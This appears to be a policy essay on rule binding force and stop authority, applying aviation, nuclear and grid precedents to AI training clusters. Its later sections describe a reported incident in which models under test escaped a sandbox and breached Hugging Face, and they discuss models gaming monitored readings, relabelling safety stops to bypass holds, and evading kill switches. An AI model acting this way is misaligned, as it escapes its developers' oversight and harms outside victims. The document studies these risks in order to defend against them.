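Pilots' discretion looks worse in routine landings. Airlines require a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is still too fast at a set height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

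Pilots have some arguments for continuing an unstable approach. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and a go-around carries its own risk of losing control of the aircraft. A working paper by RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group, also reports that just over half of the aircraft that ran off a runway on landing during a 16-year period had flown a stable approach, so the go-around rule would not have applied to them.

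The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* ranks failure to go around as the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents. An individual pilot is unlikely to learn this from experience, because a risk that is far too high for an airline can almost never show up in one career. Managers see more flights, but they also tolerate pilots' failure to go around. According to Aviation Week's *Checklist*, one of the project's main findings is that the industry's norm is to accept non-compliance.

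In slides for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the project's co-chair, Curtis (2017), recommended that airlines track compliance through flight data and set targets for it. He also recommended changing "shall" to "should" in the definition of a stable approach. A rule that pilots break 97% of the time is not mandatory in practice. Curtis's changes would relax the criteria while letting airlines see what pilots decide.

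Airline pilots mostly do not use their authority to go around, although sailors on the carriers did use their similar authority to order a landing aborted. One likely reason is that pilots are judging their own landing, with the runway in sight, rather than somebody else's, as the sailors were. An engineer who has spent weeks keeping a training run going is in the same position as the pilots when deciding whether to stop it.

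### How practice drifts from the rule

Widespread non-compliance like this usually develops gradually. The best-known explanation comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who in 1997 described work as taking place inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

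People inside these boundaries constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push them away from the economic boundary by asking for more output at lower cost, and they move away from the workload boundary by looking for easier methods. Both pressures move them towards the safety boundary. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each change is small and most do make the work more efficient.

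People can easily tell when they are nearing the economic and workload boundaries, but they usually can't see the safety boundary until someone crosses it. Backup protections make it harder to see. If one group skips a check and another group's check catches the problem, the first group concludes that its own check was unnecessary. The other group may be drawing the same conclusion about its check. Before the 2005 start-up that ended in an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, operators had routinely filled a tower above the level specified in the procedure.

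In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker considers such drift a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace. He adds in his 2003 paper that it often begins with rules written for the worst case. On an ordinary day there is time to recover from mistakes, so such a rule looks excessive and people find a quicker way. After enough days without trouble, the quicker way becomes normal, and the next shortcut starts from there.

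Adding rules can make this worse. After US fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters issued documents several inches thick that were supposed to guarantee it would never happen again. The more the rules exceed what everyday work requires, the stronger the pressure to work around them.

The conditions for drift arise much faster in a large cluster than in a refinery. Meta's Llama 3 run had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day, nearly all of them routine. If every restart required an engineer to confirm that the model had done nothing unauthorised, the engineer would perform the check about 230 times a month and would probably find nothing. Confirming might have become a reflex by the time a real case came up. This is a reason to reserve the check for restarts that need it, and to record whether people actually carry it out.

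Rasmussen was sceptical of campaigns that urge people to be careful, because the pressures towards efficiency continue after a campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and to let people practise working near it. On a cluster, that could mean showing operators how often they override a hold, before an override causes harm.

### How far the evidence carries over to a cluster

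Researchers have moved towards combining rules with discretion, but they have not agreed on how to do it. In 2022 FonCSI, a French foundation for industrial safety, held a seminar on how compliance and initiative fit together. The seminar contrasted "rule-based safety", which comes from careful design and compliance, with "managed safety", which comes from experts on the spot who can handle the unexpected. The book chapter *Approaches to Safety* distinguishes three broad approaches, ultra-adaptive, high-reliability and ultra-safe, and argues that each improves in its own way.

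A cluster probably needs more than one kind of procedure. Recovery from hardware faults is frequent and repetitive, so designers can test a fixed sequence hundreds of times and correct it. Safety stops are rare and differ from one another, so their written steps are more likely to have gaps. The nuclear results suggest that skilled people can fill many of those gaps, although in each scenario at least one crew had trouble identifying the problem or responding to it.

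Those crews also had advantages that most engineers lack. They held licences, retrained regularly on a simulator and worked in groups that included a technical adviser. The one operator who had to interpret the readings alone got the hard decision wrong. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the rest of the study, in which colleagues often supplied the better explanation. In one of the leak emergencies, three crews replaced an implausible theory with a better one, each time suggested by someone other than the person who had proposed the first.

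Training clusters also change faster than nuclear plants. Engineers may change the scheduler's settings or replace the sandbox software between shutdowns, so a correct runbook can soon go out of date. Operators therefore need to adapt more, but adapting is riskier because they have few colleagues and little practice.

During a restart, an operator has time to ask someone. The crews in the simulator consulted each other while a reactor was losing pressure, and needed only a few minutes to reach a decision. This favours requiring an engineer to get someone else's agreement before departing from a restart step. During a shutdown, waiting for agreement could allow harm to continue, and the go-around figures suggest that operators given discretion will often carry on instead of stopping.

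Symptom-based steps carry over to AI training, but they depend on readings that reflect the real state of the system. A reactor's instruments can fail, but a model in an RL run, unlike a reactor, might learn to produce better-looking readings if they earn it a higher reward. An operator deciding whether a sandbox is secure should therefore rely on measurements the model cannot alter, such as traffic counts from a network switch outside the sandbox.

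## How strictly a step can bind, and how to choose

It helps to think of binding force as a scale, because many working rules fall between fully binding and optional. For example, a rule might let an engineer depart from a restart step only if a colleague agrees.

### Five degrees of binding force

The strictest option is a technical lock, which nobody on duty can override. For example, a scheduler might keep a job on hold until two people elsewhere enter their keys. A lock works even if the operator is tired or in a hurry, but it can also block an action that is needed. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software kept the reverse thrust and the wing spoilers locked until sensors confirmed the landing, about nine seconds after the first wheels touched. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The designers had a good reason for the lock,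 because reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, as it did a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991.

A mandatory step with a waiver from above binds the people on duty, but someone with more authority can release them from it. US reactors run under licence conditions and technical specifications that limit how the plant may operate. If an unexpected, temporary breach of a limit would force a shutdown that makes nobody safer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can agree not to enforce the limit, according to its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*.

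A waiver can also come from inside the organisation. The rules on working hours at US reactors, which FindLaw reproduces, require two findings before somebody may work beyond the limits. A supervisor must assess the worker face to face, and a manager must determine that the waiver is necessary for safety or site security, not just that the site is short of staff.

If a mandatory step has an emergency deviation clause, the operator can depart from the step immediately in an emergency and account for the departure afterwards. A default step is looser because someone with authority can override it without an emergency, provided they record their reasons. Loading the latest undamaged checkpoint after a fault stop is a natural default. The operator may disregard an advisory step, such as a suggested order for reading log files, without explaining why.

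How strictly a rule binds is separate from what it fixes. *Safety rules: procedural freedom or action constraint?* (Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste, 1998) distinguishes rules that fix a goal, a way of deciding, or an action. A runbook could set the goal that no process in a sandbox can reach an outside network. It could prescribe a way of deciding, such as choosing a checkpoint only after asking the security team when the misconduct began. Or it could prescribe an action, such as disabling the sandbox gateway.

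Each of these can be mandatory or advisory. A mandatory goal requires the operator to achieve a result but lets them choose how, so a runbook author who can't foresee the right action can still make the step mandatory.

### Three deviation clauses

#### Reactors

The clause for existing US reactors is in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), at 10 CFR 50.54(x). *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 to propose it in July 1982, three years after Three Mile Island. The final rule followed in 1983.

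In an emergency, the clause permits a reasonable action that departs from the licence if that action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. The same test applies to reactors licensed under the newer Part 53, according to *Facility licensee requirements* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

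Saving equipment or keeping the plant running therefore doesn't justify a departure on its own. But an alternative rules out a departure only if it is immediately apparent, so operators don't have to search every manual while the emergency gets worse.

Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. The NRC explained in a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that this is only the minimum rank. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, even if they have no operator's licence. An industry template had required the emergency director to get a licensed operator's approval as well. The NRC let plants keep that requirement but did not insist on it.

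Passing a decision upwards can take it away from the people who know the plant best. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, who was at the prime minister's office, told plant manager Masao Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into Reactor 1. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept the pumps running. For a cluster restart, the template's double approval looks better than the NRC's minimum, because there is time for the senior person and the engineer to agree.

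#### Aircraft

The emergency clause for pilots is shorter and broader. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, 14 CFR 91.3) lets a pilot deviate from any rule in Part 91 when an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need anyone else's approval and must send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

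The duty is stricter for pilots who deviate from an air traffic control clearance. They must notify controllers as soon as possible, according to eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*. The difference makes sense because controllers have to keep other aircraft out of the way, whereas the FAA can study the event later. An engineer who departs from a shutdown step should immediately tell whoever is working on the other layers, and can explain fully once the cluster is safe.

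Copying the pilot's clause into a runbook unchanged would be risky. A pilot who breaks a rule is usually aboard the aircraft and shares the consequences of a mistake. An engineer who restarts a run too early is in no physical danger, and the people harmed may be strangers whose servers the model breaks into.

#### Power grids

After a large blackout, grid operators may have to rebuild the network from blackstart units, which are generators that can start without outside power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standard for this work, EOP-005. Version 2 required each transmission operator to carry out its restoration plan. If the operator could not execute the plan as expected, it had to use its restoration strategies instead.

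The current version, EOP-005-3, no longer has that sentence. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the grid regulator, approved the change in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018). NERC's *Mapping Document Project 2015-08 Emergency Operations* treats the old requirement as redundant because operators now have to "develop and implement" a plan. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, the text of version 3, includes the strategies in that plan, so an operator who falls back on them is arguably still following it.

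That is reasonable in principle, but a grid operator under pressure now has to infer a permission that version 2 stated explicitly. Some of the simulator crews hesitated over that kind of permission. A runbook should probably state it even if the author thinks the sentence is redundant.

The fallback was also narrower than the other two clauses. It replaced detailed steps with the strategy behind them, but it did not let operators reconnect with neighbouring grids at their own discretion. The sentences struck out in NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2016), a draft of version 3, include a requirement to reconnect only with the authorisation of the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, or under the coordinator's established procedures. The drafters removed this as a duplicate too, since other rules already give the coordinator that authority.

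| Clause | Who may depart | Ground | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Plant staff, with prior approval from at least a licensed senior operator | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | To the NRC within an hour, then in writing (under 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) |
| 14 CFR 91.3 | The pilot in command | In-flight emergency that requires immediate action | In writing, if the FAA asks |
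| EOP-005 fallback (explicit in version 2, implied in version 3) | The transmission operator | The plan cannot be executed as expected (version 2) | No separate report, but the operator keeps evidence such as logs and recordings |

### Why severe-accident guidelines stayed voluntary

Once a reactor core is badly damaged, US plants switch from their emergency procedures to severe-accident management guidelines, which help staff weigh actions that may each do harm. Venting the containment building, for example, lowers the pressure but can release radioactive gas. Plant owners adopted the guidelines voluntarily in the 1990s. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended requiring them and the NRC's staff drafted a rule, but in 2015 the commissioners kept them voluntary.

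The main argument against a requirement was that it would bring little measurable benefit, because the staff had calculated that core damage was already very unlikely and the plants already had guidelines. That mattered because the NRC generally has to show that a new requirement for existing plants would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. Another argument is that nobody can predict the exact state of a melting core, so a fixed sequence of actions could be wrong.

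On the other side, inspections in 2011 had found that plants were inconsistent in maintaining the guidelines and training people to use them. A regulator has little power over a plant that neglects voluntary guidelines. The risk calculations are also least reliable for unforeseen accidents, when staff would most need the guidelines.

Part of this disagreement disappears if the duty to have guidelines is separate from the duty to follow them. A regulator could require plants to keep guidelines up to date and practise using them, while letting staff decide whether to take each recommended action. The argument from uncertainty would then be weak, but the argument about cost would remain. A cluster's operators could likewise make it mandatory, in unfamiliar incidents, to open the guidelines and record which options were considered.

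### Criteria for placing a step

Researchers offer little help with choosing between these options. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef say surprisingly little has been written on how to decide which safety rules are needed. The cases above suggest six criteria, though nobody has tested them as a set.

The time available mainly affects who can grant an exception. A manager's waiver is useless if harm will spread before the manager can be reached, so an urgent step needs either a lock or an exception clause that the operator can use alone. If there are hours to spare, the rule can require a second person's approval.

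If the author can foresee what will be happening when the operator reaches a step, the rule can prescribe an action. Otherwise it should prescribe a goal or a way of deciding. Vague wording is a poor substitute for either, because people may read it in opposite ways, as the simulator crews did.

How strict the rule should be, and whether it should favor stopping or continuing, also depends on which error would be worse and whether the operator could reverse it. If wrongly continuing would be much worse than wrongly stopping, the rule should make continuing difficult and stopping easy. The relative severity of the two errors also determines the point at which departing from the rule becomes the better bet. Reversibility matters because an operator who learns more later can still correct a mistake that is easy to undo, but cannot recall a message the model has already sent.

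The go-around figures suggest that people who want to finish a job are poor judges of whether to abandon it. Someone who gains from continuing should therefore need another person's approval to continue, but can still have the authority to stop without it.

Finally, somebody has to be able to check whether a mandatory step was done. If the step leaves no trace, it is in practice advisory for anyone willing to skip it. The runbook's author can add a record, replace the step with a lock, or label it advisory.

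The criteria can conflict. If a step is both urgent and hard to foresee, a fixed action may be wrong, but there is no time to consult anyone. The best compromise is usually a fixed action that is safe in most situations, combined with a goal that the operator must still meet if the action fails.

#### Three cluster steps

The table applies the criteria to three steps taken after a suspected safety problem. The entries are judgements for a typical RL run with tools, and a different cluster might need different ones.

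| | Cutting a sandbox's network access | Choosing which checkpoint to load | Releasing a safety hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days | As long as the investigation takes |
| **Reversible?** | Mostly, by reconnecting it | Yes, before training resumes, if the other checkpoints still exist | Only partly, because the model may act on outside systems |
| **Foreseeable?** | Largely | Poorly, since it depends on when the misconduct began | Partly |
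| **Costlier error** | Leaving it connected | Loading a checkpoint from after the misconduct began | Releasing too early |
| **Decider gains from continuing?** | Often | Yes, because a later checkpoint saves work | Yes |
| **Can others check it?** | Yes, from traffic measured outside the sandbox | They can check the choice, but not always whether it was right | Yes, for conditions written in advance |
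| **Placing** | Mandatory action with an emergency deviation clause | Default, with a mandatory way of deciding | Technical lock with no emergency clause |

Cutting network access is the easiest step to classify. Anyone on duty should be able to do it, and the runbook should name the exact command. It should also state the goal, so an engineer whose command fails knows to stop the traffic another way, such as by switching off a port.

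The deviation clause is for the rare case in which keeping the connection open limits harm. For example, if an agent has started deleting files on somebody else's server and engineers can reverse the deletion only through that connection, they may need it for another minute. Convenience or an unfinished training episode would not justify a deviation.

A sensible default after a safety stop is to restart from the last checkpoint saved before the earliest known sign of misconduct. A fixed rule would sometimes be wrong, because investigators may later find an earlier sign or learn that the suspicious action was a disk error. Anyone who wants to use a different checkpoint should have to record the evidence for it.

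The team that would lose the work will be strongly tempted to pick a later checkpoint. Going back two days on a cluster with 10,000 GPUs discards 480,000 GPU-hours, which would cost almost $1 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That team should therefore not be the only one to decide when the misconduct began. One part of this step should be fully mandatory. Nobody may delete a checkpoint while the hold is in force, because without the older copies there may be nothing left to choose between.

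A safety hold should bind most strictly because it is hard to think of an emergency that only more training could solve. The nuclear clause exists because following the licence might endanger the public, but a stopped training run poses no comparable danger. If the cluster also runs a service that people rely on, operators should be able to restore that service without releasing the training job from the hold.

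The lock can prevent a job from starting until the right people agree, but it should never prevent anyone from stopping a job. If the lock fails or its keyholders can't be reached, the cluster stays idle. That costs money, but it is a much better failure than the one at Warsaw, where the lock stopped the pilots from slowing down.

### AI agents as operators

Some of a cluster's operators may be AI agents that read logs, diagnose faults and issue commands. Whoever writes the runbook then has to decide whether a clause giving discretion to "the operator" includes them.

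Nuclear and aviation rules already give automatic systems some authority, mostly to refuse or avoid something dangerous. The Part 53 reactor rules let a plant adjust its output to the grid's demand if a licensed operator or an automatic protection or control system can immediately refuse demands that would challenge safe operation. A person must still approve a departure from the licence in an emergency.

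Pilots may deviate from a controller's clearance when their collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a Russian crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while their system was telling them to climb. They collided with a cargo aircraft whose crew had followed its own system, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The automatic system had better information than the controller, but it had authority over only one narrow manoeuvre. A human pilot still holds the general power to break rules. Even for drones, eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives that power to the remote pilot in command.

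These precedents only partly support letting an AI agent stop a run. Engineers can test a collision-avoidance system against a defined set of situations, whereas an AI agent's behaviour is much harder to predict. The better argument, which also applied to the sailor on the carrier's deck, is that a mistaken stop usually does little harm.

Restarting after a safety stop is different because an agent investigating the stop would probably read logs that contain text written by the model in training. That text might mislead the agent, whether or not the model intended it to. The agent may also be an earlier version of the same model and share its faults. A human approver can also be wrong or deceived, but at least adds a check that does not fail for the same reasons.

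An agent could have discretion to stop a run, cut network access or refuse a restart, but not to release a safety hold. It could still collect evidence and recommend a release. Ordinary fault recovery can stay automatic, but the agent must not be able to relabel a safety stop as a fault stop, because that would let it bypass the hold. If the cause of a stop is unclear, the safety label should apply until a person changes it.

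Even an agent's power to stop a run needs limits. Suppose an agent assesses a run every ten minutes and wrongly stops it once in 1,000 assessments. At 144 assessments a day, that is about one false stop a week. If a person then takes four hours to review and release each hold, the cluster loses about 2.4% of its time. That loss may be acceptable for a run with tools, but a much higher error rate would give engineers a reason to switch the agent off.

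Stopping the model's activity is safe, but an agent could also do harm by stopping the systems that watch the model. Its authority to stop things should therefore cover training jobs, inference servers, sandboxes and outside connections, but not the monitoring software, the logs or the hold itself.

### Whether exceptions swallow the rule

A sceptic could reply that any exception will grow until the rule no longer binds anyone. Engineers can call a deadline an emergency, and managers can approve waivers out of habit. If so, it might be better to have fewer mandatory steps and allow no exceptions.

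The grid's rules on cold weather show that this worry is realistic. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas and the south-central United States led to power cuts for more than 4.5 million people, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). NERC then wrote a standard requiring generator owners to protect their equipment against freezing, but owners could declare a constraint that excused them from some of the measures.

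The regulator spent the next two and a half years trying to limit that exception. When it approved the first version in February 2023, FERC ordered NERC to ensure that owners could not use declarations to opt out of the standard. The next version still relied on terms such as "reasonable cost" and "good business practices". In June 2024 FERC told NERC to replace them with "objective, unambiguous, and auditable terms" and to check the validity of every declaration.

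Version 3, which took effect in October 2025, lists the circumstances that can count as a constraint. An outside compliance authority reviews each declaration, and owners must review the valid ones at least every 36 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators still objected that two of the listed circumstances were subjective. Those two apply when freeze protection would lead an owner to retire a plant early or cancel a new one. FERC approved the standard anyway but ordered NERC to report every two years, for a limited period, on matters including how owners use the declarations.

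It is too early to know whether these controls will work. The earlier versions did show that an exception is easier to abuse when people can invoke it because of the burden on themselves, and when nobody else checks their claim. A deviation clause for a cluster can avoid both problems by allowing deviations only to prevent harm and having someone outside the team review each one.

Without the clause permitting departures, a conscientious engineer will probably still ignore a step that would clearly do harm, but will then have a reason to hide it. Yoshida had to deceive his superiors because he had no accepted way to refuse their instruction. A clause with a duty to report at least lets the organisation find out when its rule failed.

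Counting how often operators depart from a step can show whether they are using its exception clause more than intended. Suppose the runbook's author expects the step not to fit one use in 50. If that estimate is right and the uses are independent, three or more departures in 20 uses would happen less than 1% of the time. If operators do depart that often, either the step is badly written or people are abusing the clause, and somebody needs to find out which.

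Counting will not work for safety stops if a cluster has only two or three a year. Instead, someone who was not involved has to read the report on each stop and decide whether the stated reason was real.

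## Stopping: triggers, authority and time limits

A safety stop has six steps: a person or system notices a sign of trouble, people check whether it is real, somebody decides to stop, the stop takes effect, the operators confirm that it worked, and they save the evidence. In July 2026, models whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published rules for several of the six steps.

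### The signal

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of its teams saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first sighting.

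In May, people had already seen the behaviour, so a better detector would not have helped. They needed a rule about whom to tell. Such a rule can be strict because a report takes only a few minutes, even if it turns out to be a false alarm.

A fixed list of signs that start the time limit for a stop lets software raise the alarm and spares a junior engineer from having to argue that something is serious, but a model may misbehave in a way that nobody listed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes planned triggers graded by severity, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. These triggers describe kinds of behaviour instead of particular commands, so they could cover new methods. A runbook could make the listed signs mandatory triggers that operators cannot overrule, and let anyone raise an alert about an unlisted sign they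 judge to be serious.

A list of triggers helps only where someone is monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, but those monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It now requires them for all tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is a favourable test, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour.

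The victim of an intrusion by AI agents may also notice it before the agents' operator does. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents might be responsible. Responders found the connection on July 20. A runbook should therefore give outsiders a contact who can reach someone with the power to stop a run.

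### Verification and the 30-minute limit

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

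The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. If responders had to prove misconduct before stopping a run, it would continue whenever their investigation was inconclusive. Many investigations will be inconclusive after half an hour, particularly if the alert arrives at night and the evidence is spread across several systems.

The pause is a default step with a deadline, because the responders can set it aside by showing that the alert is false. The runbook should fix in advance both the deadline and what happens when it passes. Deciding whether an alert has been shown to be false takes more judgement, since a runbook cannot list every innocent explanation. It can still set a minimum standard of evidence, such as a traffic reading from outside the sandbox, and a plausible explanation from the model should not be enough to meet it.

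"Expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", and the published rule leaves open what happens if the three teams disagree. A majority vote would be a poor solution because the research team has the most to lose from a stop. It would be safer to let any one team pause the run and to require all three to agree before it resumes.

The responders could also pause first and check afterwards. OpenAI did this with a model it used internally for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. Pausing a training run is more disruptive than pausing one person's session because it idles thousands of chips. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the alert is to be true and how much harm could occur in half an hour.

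### How likely an alert has to be

The formula for departing from a procedure also works for stops. If C is the cost of a needless stop and H the harm that a justified stop would avert, the same comparison of expected losses favours stopping when p, the probability that the alert is true, is high enough:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless stop idles 16,000 chips for six hours, and each chip costs $2.50 an hour. Then C is $240,000. If a justified stop would avert $50 million of harm, the threshold is 240,000 / 50,240,000, or about 0.5%. Stopping would break even at about 208 false alerts for every true one.

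The $50 million is an assumption, but the conclusion holds for a much smaller figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If H were only that cost, the threshold would be between 1.6% and 5.7%. Even a company that ignored the harm to victims should then stop on an alert that is 94% likely to be false.

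H includes only the harm that the stop can still prevent. If half of the $50 million has already been lost when the alert arrives, the threshold rises to about 1%. The calculation also requires putting a dollar value on all harm, and it is doubtful that anyone can estimate that value for a kind of accident that has happened only a few times.

Nobody can tell during an incident whether an alert has a 0.3% or a 0.7% chance of being true. For severe alerts, the threshold for stopping is so low that responders can seldom be confident the probability is below it, which favours a fixed rule. "Stop unless you can show the alert is false" is a reasonable approximation of the formula. The threshold for minor alerts is much higher. If a model is cheating on its tasks inside a sealed sandbox and the likely damage is $100,000 of spoiled training, a six-hour stop is worth it only if the alert is more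 than about 70% likely to be true. Responders should investigate such an alert before they halt the run.

The same arithmetic can show whether to pause before checking an alert. A half-hour pause of the 16,000 chips costs $20,000, ignoring the time the restart takes. If another half hour of activity could do $1 million of harm, pausing first is better when the alert is more than 2% likely to be true.

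### How false alarms loosen a rule

Suppose false alarms stop the run three times a week for six hours each. The run loses 18 hours a week, or 11% of its time, which costs the company $720,000. If one alert in 209 is true, which is the break-even rate in the first example, about 16 months pass between true alerts. Engineers who follow the rule will stop the run about 200 times for false alarms before they stop it for a true one, and many of them will have changed jobs by then.

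They will want to change the rule, and can do so without abolishing it. They can raise the score at which the monitor pages anyone or move a type of alert to a lower severity. Responders can also start accepting weaker evidence that an alert is false, without changing the written rule.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically because the rig's leaders did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

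Some pressure to loosen the rule is justified, because a monitor that is nearly always wrong may be badly designed. But the people whose work is interrupted should not change its threshold on their own, and nobody should change it during an incident. A reviewer outside the team could check a sample of the dismissed alerts to see how many were real.

The rule is also easier to accept when each stop disrupts less work. C falls if operators can halt one job instead of a cluster, or restart in one hour instead of six. Better monitors would raise fewer false alarms, but they need a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored.

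### Permission, duty and protection

A reliable alert doesn't help much if the person who receives it hesitates to act. The standard example is the disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On July 6, 1988, a maintenance crew removed a safety valve from a pump, and that evening the next shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas leaked out and exploded at about 10 p.m.

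Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline to shore as Piper Alpha. Both kept producing after the explosion, Claymore for well over half an hour. Pressure from their oil kept feeding the fire through Piper Alpha's damaged pipework. About 20 minutes after the explosion, the heat burst a gas pipeline from Tartan, and other gas pipelines failed later. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

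British law had made each platform's manager responsible for safety on his installation since 1971, and the managers of Claymore and Tartan were able to shut down. Accounts differ on how far they believed they needed approval from shore. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found them ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs. Shutting down earlier would not have emptied the gas pipelines, so nobody can say how many lives it would have saved.

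If a manager is allowed but not required to shut down when he sees a fire on a connected platform, stopping will cost money and he will have to explain it. Carrying on may harm people elsewhere, but he can hope that someone else will get the fire under control. If a rule requires him to shut down whenever he sees such a fire, he has to justify continuing instead.

People with a duty to stop also need protection, because they will look for ways around a duty that could end their careers. The US Navy protects sailors who suspend flight operations and turn out to be wrong. British employment law makes it unfair to dismiss employees for taking appropriate steps to protect others from danger that they reasonably believed to be serious and imminent, unless the steps were seriously negligent. Such laws do little about a poor performance review or a stalled promotion. A developer could promise not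 to penalise engineers for stopping in good faith, and could charge the lost computing time to a central budget rather than to the engineer's team.

The engineers who run a training cluster's sandboxes, inference servers or network gateway may see signs of trouble in another team's run while their own service keeps it going. They should have a duty to cut off that run without waiting for its team to ask. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run, and it would make sense for those rules to include these engineers.

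Governments may eventually be able to order stops too, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow in the United States. But an official is unlikely to hear about an incident in time to intervene in the first hour.

### Carrying out the stop

OpenAI responded to the July incident with a broad stop. It says it paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that on July 20 it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training.

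A fixed rule suits a broad first stop, because responders can apply it without knowing which runs are involved. The stop also halts some harmless work, but responders can restart that work within hours. Deciding which workloads are harmless requires judgement and knowledge of each one, so it should come after the stop.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for stopping individual jobs. Each job must register with this central service and link to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. As ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains, the inference servers check with Control Room before generating output for a job. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions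 to cope with the volume of requests.

If Control Room fails, the servers deny all requests until it recovers, according to OpenAI's post of November 9 as quoted by The Indian Express. One fault in Control Room can therefore stop every research job at once, so in Perrow's terms the safeguard has coupled jobs that were previously separate. If outages are frequent, researchers will probably ask for a bypass, which could defeat the whole system.

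#### What the stated times add up to

| Stage | Stated time | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff | 30 minutes, as a goal | When the monitoring system surfaces the activity |
| Checking the alert | 30 minutes | When the responders are paged |
| Stopping model output | 35 seconds at most | When Control Room receives the instruction |
| **Total** | **60 minutes 35 seconds** | |

The total is an estimate of the slowest normal case, not a guarantee from OpenAI. Responders may stop a run sooner, and alerts may be faster now than in August, when OpenAI published the first two figures. But only the last figure is a technical maximum. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of it and no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

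If a stop takes effect after an hour, an agent that issues one command every ten seconds (an assumed rate) would issue about 360 commands in that time, and a run may have thousands of agents.

The clock also excludes the time between the first harmful action and its detection, and it never starts if the monitor misses the behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

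When Control Room stops the model's output, the job's own code keeps running, and a command that the model issued earlier may still be running in a sandbox. Control Room also cannot reach a program that the model planted on an outside server. Responders therefore need to cut network access and end the sandboxes as well.

### Automatic trips

An automatic trip stops a system without waiting for a person. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems such as these to handle faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, because operators need time to understand what is happening. OpenAI's rule instead relies on people during that period, giving responders 30 minutes to decide while the model may still be acting.

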